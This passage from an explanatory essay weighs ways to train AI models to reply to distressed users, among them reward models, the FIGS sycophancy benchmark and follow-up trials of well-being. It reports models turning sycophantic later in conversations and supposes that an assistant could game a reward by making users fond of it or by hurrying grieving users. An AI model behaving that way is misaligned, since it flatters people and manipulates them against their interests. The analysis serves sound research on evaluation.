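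There is also some risk that a model learns GPT-4o's preferences instead of the therapists'. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained matched GPT-4o's choices on about 98% of the test pairs, more often than the therapists had on their sample. The test pairs were easier, because each compared the best reply to a message with the worst, but that may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the criteria capture something that general-purpose reward models can miss. One well-regarded model of that kind matched the choices only 57.9% of the time, not much better than chance, though a much larger one matched them 87.3% of the time.

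Expert raters can also like warm replies as much as other people do. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on warmth and effectiveness. They also ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

### Scoring honesty and warmth separately

Another option is to write better rules for an automatic judge. Some existing rules can penalise kindness. ELEPHANT, for instance, counts emotional validation toward sycophancy, so an assistant could improve its score by ignoring the death of a user's father. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, try to avoid this by scoring sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which covers whether the assistant acknowledges what the user shared, describes it accurately (not calling a frustrated user "traumatized", for example) and leaves decisions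 to them.

A language model plays the user for five messages, reacting to the assistant's replies and often pressing for a particular answer. Another model then judges the whole conversation. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test sycophancy and 110 test validation. The table gives failure rates for two of the eight models.

| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
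| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, told to put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, told to put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Telling a model to put accuracy first made it more honest but colder. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth did better, cutting Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's to 8.2% without increasing validation failures. However, Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

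FIGS doesn't test whether a reply hurries the person. Its rules allow a brief acknowledgement, and none covers whether advice came too early, so one sentence of accurate sympathy followed by five suitable tips should pass. In the test that comes closest, the judge ignores the warm words and checks whether the rest of the reply still addresses the person who wrote. A generic list of coping steps might fail that test.

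The results show that a study of first replies can miss most sycophancy failures. In the conversations without special instructions, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. Each conversation had five replies, so an even spread would put 80% of failures after the first, and the simulated users often keep pressing. But an assistant that seems balanced at first can still become sycophantic by the fourth reply.

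Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to use their judge as a reward. Its scores agree with people's scores about as well as people agree with each other. But a model trained to maximise those scores would learn how the judge applies ten rules, which could drift away from honesty and kindness as training went on.

### A trial that followed people up

Developers could also stop relying on opinions about replies and look at what happens to the people who receive them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial with 2,302 people from across the UK. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. The groups differed in whether its prompt stressed safety, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had personal information about the participant. A ninth group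 talked to it about hobbies. Everyone reported their mood and well-being before and after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The share was 77.7% when GPT-4o had personal information and 73.6% when it did not. Even among people who considered their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, which suggests that some people counted casual suggestions.

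In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, getting personal advice temporarily lowered people's well-being, but at the follow-up a few weeks later they were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies. The dip must have appeared right after the conversation, since the researchers took no other measurement before the follow-up. Rewarding an assistant for users' mood at the end of the conversation would therefore have favoured chatting about hobbies over talking about a problem, while rewarding it for their well-being at the follow-up would have favoured neither.

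The trial makes it hard to treat people's willingness to act on advice as a sign that the advice is good for them. It doesn't show that the advice was useless, because twenty minutes is a short time, every participant had a conversation of some kind, and a person can sort out a dispute at work without scoring higher on a well-being questionnaire. The participants also came from the general public and weren't selected for being in distress. Since all eight prompts were designed to produce advice, the trial can't show whether listening for longer would have helped more.

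People may also overstate how much they act on advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

### Later outcomes as a training signal

Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to offer an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being, suggest asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers could use established questionnaires about life satisfaction, along with questions about the decision they discussed. They would use the answers only to test models at first, and to train them once the measures have been shown to work.

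The biggest obstacle is noise. Suppose asking a question before giving advice raises people's well-being scores a month later by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations normally takes about 16/d² people per group, so this trial would need about 6,400 in each. Detecting a 55:45 preference among raters takes only about 800 comparisons.

Recruiting 12,800 people would be expensive. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a Google DeepMind model on five consecutive days. They paid participants $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes, plus $4 for finishing, or about $47 each. At the same hourly rate, paying 12,800 people for a 20-minute conversation and a ten-minute follow-up would cost about $128,000, and the study would only show which of two styles of reply worked better. A company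 could survey its own users for free, but the people who answer may be the ones who are doing well or who still like the product.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people's views of the assistant's usefulness and competence, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, and much less because it knew about them. A user's later opinion of an assistant therefore partly reflects familiarity. Asking users about their lives would be better than asking what they think of the assistant. But if users who are fond of an assistant give more favourable reports, an assistant rewarded for those reports might still learn to make users fond of it.

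Following up with users also puts their privacy at risk. A company that asks the bereaved user six weeks later how they are sleeping has to keep a record that they wrote about their father's death and link it to their answer. Some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone to know, and a message about it weeks later could upset them or reach someone who shares their phone. Anderson and colleagues agree that this risk is real and ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. But voluntary follow-ups would produce smaller, less representative samples.

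Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. If a developer rewards better mood after six weeks, the assistant may learn to hurry grieving users to feel better by then, perhaps by steering them back to work and regular routines. A user who felt numb for a month and then began to cry would count as a failure. Measuring mood later would still set a deadline for feeling better.

Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's role, see its reasons for pushing back and overrule it, but accept that default settings and labels would still influence people. Users could also say at the start what they hope to get from the conversation. That would work well for someone who has to write a funeral speech, but a person who has only said that they feel nothing may not yet know what they want.
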